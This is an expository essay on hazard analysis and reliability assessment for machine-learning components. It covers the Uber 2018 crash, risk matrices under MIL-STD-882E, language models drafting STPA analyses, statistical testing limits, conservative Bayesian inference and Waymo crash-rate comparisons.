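| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
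| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's previous positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. Even if it had recognised her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by continuously classifying someone as a pedestrian and measuring their movement.

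The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when this second began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

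The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts would have missed this hazard. An STPA of the braking command would have included the case in which the command comes too late, and in hindsight the one-second delay is an obvious way for that to happen. But Uber already had the information it needed about pedestrians. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained operators to deal with them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

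Uber was relying on the operator to prevent a crash. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. The Uber division responsible employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

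Salay and colleagues had described part of this problem a year earlier. As automation improves, drivers may stop paying attention and lose the skill to intervene, which can cause harm without any malfunction. The vehicle standard they studied defined a hazard as the result of malfunctioning behaviour, so they recommended a broader definition.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay in braking and re-enabled Volvo's safety systems. These changes could help even when the classifier is wrong. Uber then simulated the crash with newer software and reported that the car would have recognised the woman, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. But its engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so the simulation is weak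 evidence of how the software would handle hazards they had not yet discovered.

### Comparing the methods

Specialists disagree about which method is best. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote the standard handbook on STPA, say that it takes less time than older methods and finds more causes. Qi and colleagues started from HAZOP because they consider it easier to carry out and explain. A fair test would have separate teams apply each method to the same learned component, then compare their lists with the hazards that appeared in use. Neither Schmitt and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues ran such a test, and the Army briefing does not report one. Until there is better evidence, combining the methods is probably most sensible. For instance, analysts could use STPA to find unsafe commands and the pipeline version of FMEA to look for weaknesses in the network that produces them.

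### Language models as hazard analysts

These analyses take a lot of work. In STPA, a system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions, and then 320 loss scenarios. So researchers have tried giving some of the work to large language models.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook. The model received the losses, the hazards and a diagram of the control structure, and generated 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as incorrect. They rated 49 of the loss scenarios as correct and useful. These results are much better than those of two earlier studies, in which at most about half of the output was correct.

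The ratings may be too generous. The prompt included some hazards from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned these hazards. The raters accepted all 22 as correct and useful, including a satellite communication error that is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the example in training. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the exact success rates are a poor guide to current models.

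A more serious limitation is that the raters judged only what the model wrote and did not measure how many real hazards it left out. A model could get a perfect score with 50 sensible entries and still miss a fatal hazard.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem. Their software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the language model must either fill it in or explain why it does not apply. The model cannot skip an entry, but it can still omit a controller or command, because it proposes those too. The researchers tested five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and the automatic landing of a drone. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list may be more thorough, or it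 may just divide the same hazards more finely.

Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the hazard-analysis software itself, and checked the results for eight safety principles, such as logging every call to the model. Two stronger models together covered all eight, while a weaker pair covered three. The researchers take this as evidence that model ability is the limiting factor. But they scored coverage by keyword search, and the weaker pair covered six principles in a run without the written guidance that the software normally supplies. The score therefore depends on more than model ability, and it does not measure whether the hazards were real or the list was complete.

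Researchers could estimate how often a model misses hazards by giving it the designs of systems that later had accidents, without mentioning the accidents, and checking whether it identifies the hazards. Uber's 2018 self-driving car design would be a poor test because the crash is so well known that reports of it are almost certainly in the model's training data.

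## What a risk matrix can and cannot rank

After analysts list the hazards, an assessor can rate each one with a risk matrix. The table shows the matrix from MIL-STD-882E, with the monetary loss for each severity category. The probabilities are only examples from an appendix.

| Likelihood | Example probability | Catastrophic (1): $10 million or more | Critical (2): $1 million to under $10 million | Marginal (3): $100,000 to under $1 million | Negligible (4): under $100,000 |
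|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | 0.01 to under 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 0.001 to under 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 0.000001 to under 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E) | Under 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The severity category and likelihood level form a code, which the matrix converts into a risk level. For example, the robot delivering its package to the wrong person is catastrophic, so if the assessor judges the likelihood to be remote, the code is 1D and the risk is serious. The table omits the level for eliminated hazards. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a hazard to that level.

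The remote band covers a factor of a thousand, while each of the two bands above it covers a factor of ten. A briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, explains that the committee that chose the numbers had too few levels to go down tenfold each time, so it skipped from one in a thousand to one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainable.

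### Reversed rankings

Suppose a system has two hazards. The first has a 0.011 chance of causing a loss of $110,000, which is probable and marginal (3B), so the risk is serious. The second has a 0.0009 chance of causing a loss of $9 million, which is remote and critical (2D), so the risk is medium. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $1,210 for the first and $8,100 for the second, so the matrix gives the lower rating to the hazard with nearly seven times the expected loss.

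Many people would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of disaster. This preference makes the ranking look worse, because they would most want to avoid the $9 million loss.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such reversals are a general problem. On a graph of likelihood against severity, all the risks with an expected loss of $5,000 form a downward-sloping curve, because a larger loss needs a smaller probability to give the same expected loss. The edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve cuts across them. Wherever an edge separates two ratings, some risks on the higher-rated side have a smaller expected loss than some on the lower-rated side.

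Risks within a cell can also differ widely. In the military matrix, the expected loss from a remote and critical mishap can range from $1 to almost $10,000. The catastrophic category has no upper limit, so accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill a thousand go in the same column. Cox calls this range compression, and estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If frequent mishaps tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is common, the ratings can be worse than random.

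Cox also worked out what a matrix would need to do to be at least roughly consistent with expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the three conditions:

- Every risk in the top level must be larger than every risk in the bottom level.
- A gradual increase in both likelihood and severity must not take a risk straight from the bottom level to the top.
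- Risks of equal size should get equal ratings, at least at the two extremes.

A three-by-three matrix with three risk levels can meet these conditions in only one way. The left column and bottom row must be low, the top right cell high and the other three cells medium.

For monetary losses, the military matrix meets the first condition if a program uses the example probabilities, because every high cell then represents an expected loss of at least $10,000 and every low cell a loss of under $1,000. It also meets the second, since no low cell touches a high one, even at a corner. It fails the third because a marginal and improbable mishap is rated medium with an expected loss of under $1, while a negligible and occasional one is rated low but can have an expected loss of nearly $1,000. If the inputs are right, an assessor can therefore trust this matrix to separate high risks from low ones,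 but not to rank medium and serious risks.

The inputs to a risk matrix are often doubtful too. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpret verbal descriptions of likelihood very differently, even when given guidelines on what the words mean. It also cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which three quarters of the responses on a five-point scale were a three or a four. A review of 30 oil-industry papers in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* lists a similar tendency, centring bias, among the known flaws of risk matrices.

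### The case for using one anyway

Matrices remain popular partly because they are easy to use and their traffic-light colours are easy to understand. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but acknowledges both advantages, and adds that people often recommend matrices when they have little or no data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's warning with data on a public health risk, consider a matrix useful for promoting discussion about which risks are high and which are low.

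In US defence programs, the matrix also determines who must accept each risk. This only requires the worst risks to reach the most senior officials, so a complete ranking isn't needed. Cox's first condition helps ensure that the worst risks do reach them. The code for each risk also shows its severity and likelihood separately. According to another briefing from the trade association, codes such as 3D replaced an older value from 1 to 20. Both 1E and 3C are medium risks, but an official can tell from the codes that 1E is a possible but very unlikely death and 3C is a lesser injury that is much more likely.

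This is a good defence of using the matrix to record and approve decisions, but reversals matter here too. In the example above, the program manager could accept the $9 million hazard, while the $110,000 hazard would have to go to a more senior official. The defence also doesn't apply to budgeting. Cox argues that an organisation cannot use the categories to decide how to divide its money between mitigations, because they don't show how much risk each measure would remove or what it would cost.

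### Likelihood per what?

MIL-STD-882E tells programs to define the size of the fleet but lets them choose the exposure over which they state a likelihood. Its examples include flight hours, miles driven and the life of one item. The standard's verbal and numerical descriptions of likelihood are hard to reconcile. A "probable" mishap will happen several times in the life of an item, yet its example probability is below 0.1. Both can be true only if the number refers to an exposure much shorter than the item's life.

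The choice can change the risk level even for an ordinary vehicle. Robert Smith's *Quantitative vs. Qualitative ESOH Risk Assessments Using the 882E Risk Matrix* (2012) gives figures for the MRAP, a mine-resistant armoured vehicle. The US military had 20,000 of them in theatre in September 2012. There had been 751 rollovers since November 2007, 21 of which killed a total of 32 Americans. Smith rates the likelihood as occasional because such accidents will happen several times across a fleet.

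If we assume the fleet size was constant, there were 0.00105 fatal rollovers per vehicle over those five years. That is just inside the occasional band, so the risk is high. The same accidents give a rate of about 0.0002 per vehicle per year, which is remote, so the risk is only serious.

The choice matters even more for a learned component that runs many times a day in many copies. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, distinguish the chance that a particular interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year. If the chance per interaction is one in a million and people use the system ten million times a year, the expected number of harmful interactions is ten a year. If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful interaction in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000,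 or about 99.995 per cent. A catastrophic harm would therefore be rated remote, and the risk serious, when measured per interaction, but frequent, and the risk high, when measured per year.

But errors in a learned component may not be independent, because every copy of a network has the same weaknesses. If a particular kind of wet street always caused ten harmful errors together, the system would still average ten errors a year, but they would come in batches of ten, about once a year on average. The chance of a year with any harm would fall to about 63 per cent, while the harm in a bad year would be much greater. Neither the annual probability nor the probability per interaction measures how many people a single fault could hurt, so the assessor also needs to consider that.

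Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies could choose whichever definition gives their system the lowest rating. A company might also collect less data if it were allowed to assign zero probability to harms it had never observed. They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations. For example, an assessor could report the likelihood both per use and per year for the whole fleet.

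### Weak estimates look like strong ones

A code also doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. An assessor might rate the failure of a knee motor as remote (D) after millions of hours on a test bench, and give a recognition network's mistakes the same rating after a few tests with synthetic images.

A system can pass every test and still have an uncertain risk rating. In Smith's example, a system completes 577 trials without failing, which shows at 95 per cent confidence only that its probability of failure is below about 0.0052. That probability could be classed as improbable, remote or occasional. The risk of a catastrophic mishap could then be medium, serious or high, so the test results do not determine who should accept it. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is often the weakest assumption for a learned component.

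Gasiola and colleagues describe two opposite ways to deal with such uncertainty. A cautious assessor could deliberately overestimate the risk by using the upper end of the plausible range, while one who wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation could use the lower end. Their ratings might differ by two levels, and a reader who saw only the code would not know which approach the assessor used.

### Defining likelihood by model performance

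MIL-STD-882E does not tell assessors how to handle these problems in learned components. According to a 2023 briefing from the same trade association, the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. Mutuel lists both among the topics for the standard's planned successor, MIL-STD-882F. MIL-STD-882E rates software by how much control it has instead of by likelihood. Assessors who want to keep the likelihood rows could try to define them more precisely.

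One option is to convert measured performance into a likelihood band. Smith does this for conventional systems. If a simulation produces 125 failures in 500,000 runs, the probability of failure is 0.00025, which falls in the "remote" band. Engineers could similarly classify a network's failures as "remote" if it makes fewer than a set number of errors per thousand test images. They would then have something to measure and less room to interpret the word differently.

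But a network's error rate differs from the rate at which it causes mishaps. Suppose again that the robot's network wrongly accepts one look-alike in a hundred. An assessor who used that figure as the likelihood of a mishap would rate the likelihood probable and the risk high. But the robot can make this mistake only when it meets a look-alike. If that happens on one delivery in a thousand, the chance of a mishap is one in 100,000 per delivery, so the likelihood is remote and the risk is serious. A fleet that makes 20,000 deliveries a year has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one such mishap that year, so the likelihood is frequent and the risk is high again.

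The conversion replaces one guess about likelihood with questions about the network, its surroundings and the amount of use. This is an improvement because the assessor can investigate each question separately. But the estimate is still uncertain because it depends on assumptions that somebody has to check, including how often the robot will meet a look-alike and whether the test images represent the people it will see.

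Smith's own calculation shows how an exact number can make such assumptions easy to miss. He multiplies the simulated failure rate of 0.00025 by 0.0052, the upper limit from the 577 trials, to get a combined probability of 0.0000013, which falls in the "remote" category. Multiplying the two is valid only if the failures are independent. The result is also so close to the category's lower boundary that about 170 more trials without a failure would move it to "improbable". For a catastrophic mishap, that would lower the risk from serious to medium, although the system would be unchanged.

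### Adding an uncertainty rating

Another option is to rate the evidence separately. The motor might then get "1D, strong evidence" and the network "1D, weak evidence", so readers can see which estimate is weak. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly distinguish a claim about safety from an assessor's confidence in it. They ask assessors to write down the reasons for doubting a claim, such as insufficient testing or personal bias, and then address each one.

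Turning those doubts into a rating is harder. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the method for combining them, a "calculus of confidence", as a research topic. In many cases, people just judge whether any significant doubt remains. Two assessors could disagree about what counts as "weak" evidence as easily as about what counts as "remote".

An organisation would also need a rule for weak evidence. It could require a more senior official to accept any risk with a poorly supported rating. It could instead use the upper end of the plausible range for the probability, in which case 577 trials without a failure would give a rating of occasional, and a catastrophic mishap would remain a high risk. Both rules are cautious, but many new learned components would then get the same high rating, so the matrix would do little to distinguish between them.

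Weather agencies and others who issue public warnings also use risk matrices. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes deriving the warning level from a probabilistic forecast of a hazard's severity or impact, and provides a consistent way to evaluate the warnings afterwards. This approach deals with uncertainty more directly than a separate label does. It is probably less useful for rare mishaps, because an assessor might wait years for enough outcomes to judge the forecasts.

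### Composite scores

A more ambitious approach is to combine many factors into one number. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose such a score for AI systems. They sorted more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group gets a likelihood score, L, from zero to five, based on how many reports it has, and an impact score, I, from one to five. The formula converts these into a value between zero and one:

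U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25)

U has a weight of 35 per cent in the final score. The other 65 per cent comes from five ratings of the system and its setting: the sensitivity of its use, the level of regulation, its technical exposure, its public exposure, and the risk left after safeguards.

For a public chatbot, those five ratings add 0.438 to the score of every vulnerability, however unlikely or harmless it is. The 29 scores all fall between 0.438 and 0.770. A score must be below 0.30 to count as minimal and at least 0.85 to count as critical, so none of this chatbot's vulnerabilities could be in either tier. The combination can also reverse rankings. With the suggested ratings for a medical diagnostic assistant, a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero would score about 0.56, which is higher than the chatbot's score of 0.543 for failing to pass a problem to a human, a failure that has happened.

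The formula for U also fails to do what Muhammad and colleagues intend, which is to amplify the most serious combinations of likelihood and impact. U rises more slowly as LI increases. Raising LI from 0 to 5 adds 0.451, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041.

The likelihood score is based on the number of reports and isn't adjusted for how many people used the systems or how often. Harms that are easy to notice will presumably have more reports than gradual or hidden ones. Toxic output and misinformation have 66 reports and the maximum likelihood score, while deployment drift, in which a model's performance worsens as conditions change, has 13 reports and a score of two. Two groups have a likelihood score of zero despite having two and three reports, so their impact scores of two and four make no difference to their final scores.

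Muhammad and colleagues try to represent uncertainty by recalculating the score 1,000 times with slightly different inputs. For all ten vulnerabilities they tested, the standard deviation was between 0.011 and 0.015. The spread was almost the same for discriminatory outcomes, which had 57 reports, as for misplaced trust caused by a system's interface, which had two. It depends mainly on the input ranges the researchers chose, such as 10 per cent above or below each likelihood score, so it is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

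CORTEX may still be useful as a checklist, because it prompts an organisation to consider regulation, public exposure and missing safeguards. When used to rank risks, it keeps the faults of the matrix and makes them harder to see. A reader can tell from the code 1D that a mishap would be catastrophic and is supposedly remote, but cannot tell either from a score of 0.705.

A simpler remedy is to keep the matrix and record the figures behind each code. With the invented figures above, the robot's entry would give the risk as 1D per delivery and 1A per year for a fleet making 20,000 deliveries. It would also record that the network wrongly accepted one look-alike in a hundred, that the test images had synthetic backgrounds, and that nobody had measured how often the robot meets a look-alike. An official could then see that the fleet's risk is high and which number to ask for before signing.

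## Estimating how often a learned component fails

The most direct way to measure an error rate, such as the robot's one look-alike in a hundred, is to run the component many times and count its failures. The hoped-for count for a safety-critical component is zero, so an assessor needs to know how much a test without failures proves.

Suppose the network fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely, and statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

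(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials. After 577 clean trials, for example, the limit is 0.0052.

To show that a component fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million clean trials. A fleet of robots making 20,000 deliveries a year would take 150 years to complete that many. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, testers need three billion clean hours, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the component, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need 4.7 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim.

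The 95 per cent figure means that a network with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular network's failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs to estimate how likely the network was to meet the limit before the test began.

### Why testing runs out

A target of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that civil aviation uses this figure for catastrophic failures. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

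In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see such a system fail once. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its hourly failure rate is a tenth of that in the example above. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are expensive.

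Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the component makes decisions rarely. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Butler and Finelli calculate that the testing time would fall to 1.3 years for a system that handled one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. The robot decides whether to hand over its package only once per delivery, and testers can show the network thousands of faces in an hour. Faster testing therefore helps with that decision, but not with steering around pedestrians, which requires frequent decisions.

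Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagine an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time T without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t), so it has only an even chance of lasting another T. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving the program even odds of surviving another billion.

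Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, testing had lasted 22 times as long as the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures, 70 times as long.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

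### What the limit assumes

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials resemble real use, the trials are independent, and the component stays the same. Learned components make all three conditions hard to meet.

Three million failure-free trials in a simulator put an upper bound on the failure rate only in that simulator. Similarly, testing the robot on dry summer streets measures its reliability only in those conditions, and distribution shift can make a network perform far worse elsewhere. Writing about ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini said that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment well enough to use a reliability figure from one environment in another.

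Independence is easy to overstate when the data come from a camera. At ten frames a second, a robot collects three million frames in about 83 hours. But if it sees each passer-by for five seconds, those frames show only 60,000 people, and the 50 frames of each person are nearly identical. Counting people instead of frames raises the upper limit on the failure rate from one in a million to one in 20,000. The limit should be higher still if many of the people walked down the same street in the same light.

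*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) represents this dependence with a second unknown, the probability that a run fails given that the previous run failed. Tests without failures provide almost no evidence about this probability, because none of the runs comes after a failure.

Retraining breaks the third condition, so a strict assessor would reset the count of clean trials to zero. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to ordinary software. A bad repair can do unlimited damage, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failures.

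Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned move. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To find out which, testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation.

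Salako and Muhammad give an example log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A cruder log would record four failures without distinguishing the two types, although a missed danger is presumably much worse than a false alarm. They show that assessors who try to use such crude data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also accept that treating successive decisions as independent is at best an approximation.

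### Weighting errors by how often they would matter

If the test inputs do not occur in the same proportions as the inputs in use, an assessor can correct for the difference. Software engineers call the pattern of inputs in use the operational profile. The assessor divides the possible inputs into groups, estimates the failure rate in each group, and weights it by how often that group occurs:

overall failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of use × failure rate in the group)

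Suppose the robot's network wrongly accepts one look-alike in 1,000 on dry days, one in 100 in the rain and one in 10 on wet nights. If 90 per cent of its encounters with look-alikes happen on dry days, 9 per cent in the rain and 1 per cent on wet nights, the overall rate is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.001, or 0.0028. If the operator then adds evening deliveries, so that wet nights rise to 10 per cent and dry days fall to 81 per cent, the rate rises to 0.0117, about four times as high, even though the network has not changed. A test with equal numbers of images from each condition would give 0.037, which is too high for both schedules.

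*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea at a much finer scale. The method divides the inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. It uses collected data to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell during use, and tests random inputs from each cell to estimate the cell's failure rate. A network that stays correct when an image changes slightly therefore gets a lower estimated failure rate.

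The method was tested on three artificial tasks in which a network labels points in a square. With 62,500 cells, the first task gave an estimated failure rate of 0.004891 and a 97.5 per cent upper limit of 0.004899. The upper limits for the other two were 0.0083 and 0.0053. All these figures are above one in 250, even though the tasks are far simpler than recognising a person in the street.

Even these figures may understate how often the networks fail. In the first task, the network mislabelled 1.8 per cent of the ordinary test points, nearly four times the estimated rate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness, but their method could also contribute. Where a cell contains no collected example, they treat the network's most common answer as correct, so a cell that the network consistently gets wrong counts as a success. The upper limit also seems too close to the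 estimate. The paper gives a variance of 0.000004, which would put the limit at about 0.0088 by the paper's own formula. The published limit follows only if the stated variance is actually the standard deviation.

Images have too many cells to check them all, so the researchers compressed the images and tested a random sample of cells for two standard image collections, an underwater vehicle, and a wheeled robot. Training the wheeled robot's network to resist small changes reduced its average precision at detecting traffic signs from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and the researchers concluded that such a large loss can make a network less reliable overall.

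The method improves on a single test score by making the assumptions about use explicit, but it still needs data that represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect similar amounts of every kind of input, because they want the network to do well on all of them or don't yet know how people will use it.

### Limits calculated from the training data

Learning theory offers a way to estimate errors on new inputs from errors on the training examples. A generalization bound is a guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the true error rate will exceed the training error rate by no more than a certain gap. In a classic version, the gap is roughly

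√(V / N)

where N is the number of training examples and V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the model is. A very flexible model can fit its training examples by memorising them, so its training score says less about new inputs.

Because of the square root, making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network with a VC dimension of 100,000. To bring the gap down to one in 100,000, its developers would need around 10^15 examples. With a million examples, the gap would be about 0.3, which is almost useless for a safety case.

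Testing takes far fewer resources where it is possible. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 trials on fresh examples without an error would show an error rate below one in 100,000, however flexible the network is. A generalization bound needs no separate test set, but it also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so it does not protect against distribution shift.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using these bounds when calculating a system's hazard rate. They acknowledged that even the newer bounds were wrong by orders of magnitude, although they tended to rank networks in the right order. That could help a developer choose between two networks, but it would not give an assessor a usable rate. A year later, Delseny and colleagues, who came largely from the aviation,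 rail and car industries, concluded that the approach was theoretically correct but impractical.

### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Assessors usually have evidence besides the test. For example, they may know that the car has a simple, thoroughly verified emergency-stop system built without machine learning. Bayesian methods combine such prior knowledge with test results, but they normally require the assessor to specify a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. Few assessors could justify one, and if the test produces no failures, the estimate depends heavily on which distribution they choose.

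Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal, ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer. If the assessor wants to claim that the rate is below p, and sees n clean miles, the confidence in the claim is at least

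θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The least favourable distribution puts all the assessor's doubt at a failure rate of p, the lowest rate that matters and therefore the hardest to detect by testing.

In their example, the claim is that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile. The goal is to be a hundred times safer. Setting the confidence to 95 per cent and solving for n gives

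n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10 and 90 per cent, and the other two follow from the formula. The 3/n rule gives 275 million miles, which is about what this method requires when the assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the car has met its goal. The last row shows how much the prior matters, since an assessor who begins 95 per cent sure needs no road test.

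A high prior is hard to justify from past products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a company's last n products all succeeded, and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would therefore justify 90 per cent confidence in the ninth product. But confirming that even one of those earlier cars was a hundred times safer than a human driver would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles, by the 3/n rule. Most of the confidence would therefore have to come from the verified safety system and from evidence that it can prevent the accidents in question.

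The method is more useful for modest targets. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, an assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence that the system meets the goal needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule. However long the test, the method cannot support a claim of a failure rate lower than the goal.

### Carrying evidence across a change

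Since developers keep retraining their networks, an assessor would like to reuse some of the old mileage. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to account for how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no more driving. It needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99 per cent confident, and about 170 million at 80 per cent, which is far more than the old version needed.

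That last result seems absurd, but it comes from uncertainty about the new version. The assessor had good grounds to expect the old version to meet its goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. That leaves a one-in-five chance that the new version is worse by an unknown amount, and only miles driven by the new version can reduce that chance. Developers who want to keep the benefit of past testing therefore need strong evidence about what retraining changed.

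The same calculation applies to a move to another city or season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through winter and is about to drive through summer. Difficult conditions make up 14 per cent of situations in winter and 9 per cent in summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 failure-free summer situations, the confidence that the car fails in fewer than one situation in 1,000 is 84 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 90 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer situations would.

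An old trial is thus worth roughly an eighth of a new one in this example, and further winter driving adds less and less. The figures come from assumed inputs, not a real car. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the software fixed and leave updates to future work, so a car retrained in the spring would need a more cautious calculation.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to test some of this on real roads. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the taxi company Waymo, compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The cars had driven those 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from reports to the federal road safety regulator, and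 matched the human figures to the same places and types of road and vehicle.

Compared with human drivers, the cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those that caused an injury were 96 per cent less frequent (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and those that set off an airbag were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98 per cent). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common for the cars.

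Even the unfavourable ends of those intervals are large improvements, so the evidence for injuries is strong. Deaths are too rare for the same distance to provide much evidence about them. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be an average of 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 54 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death.

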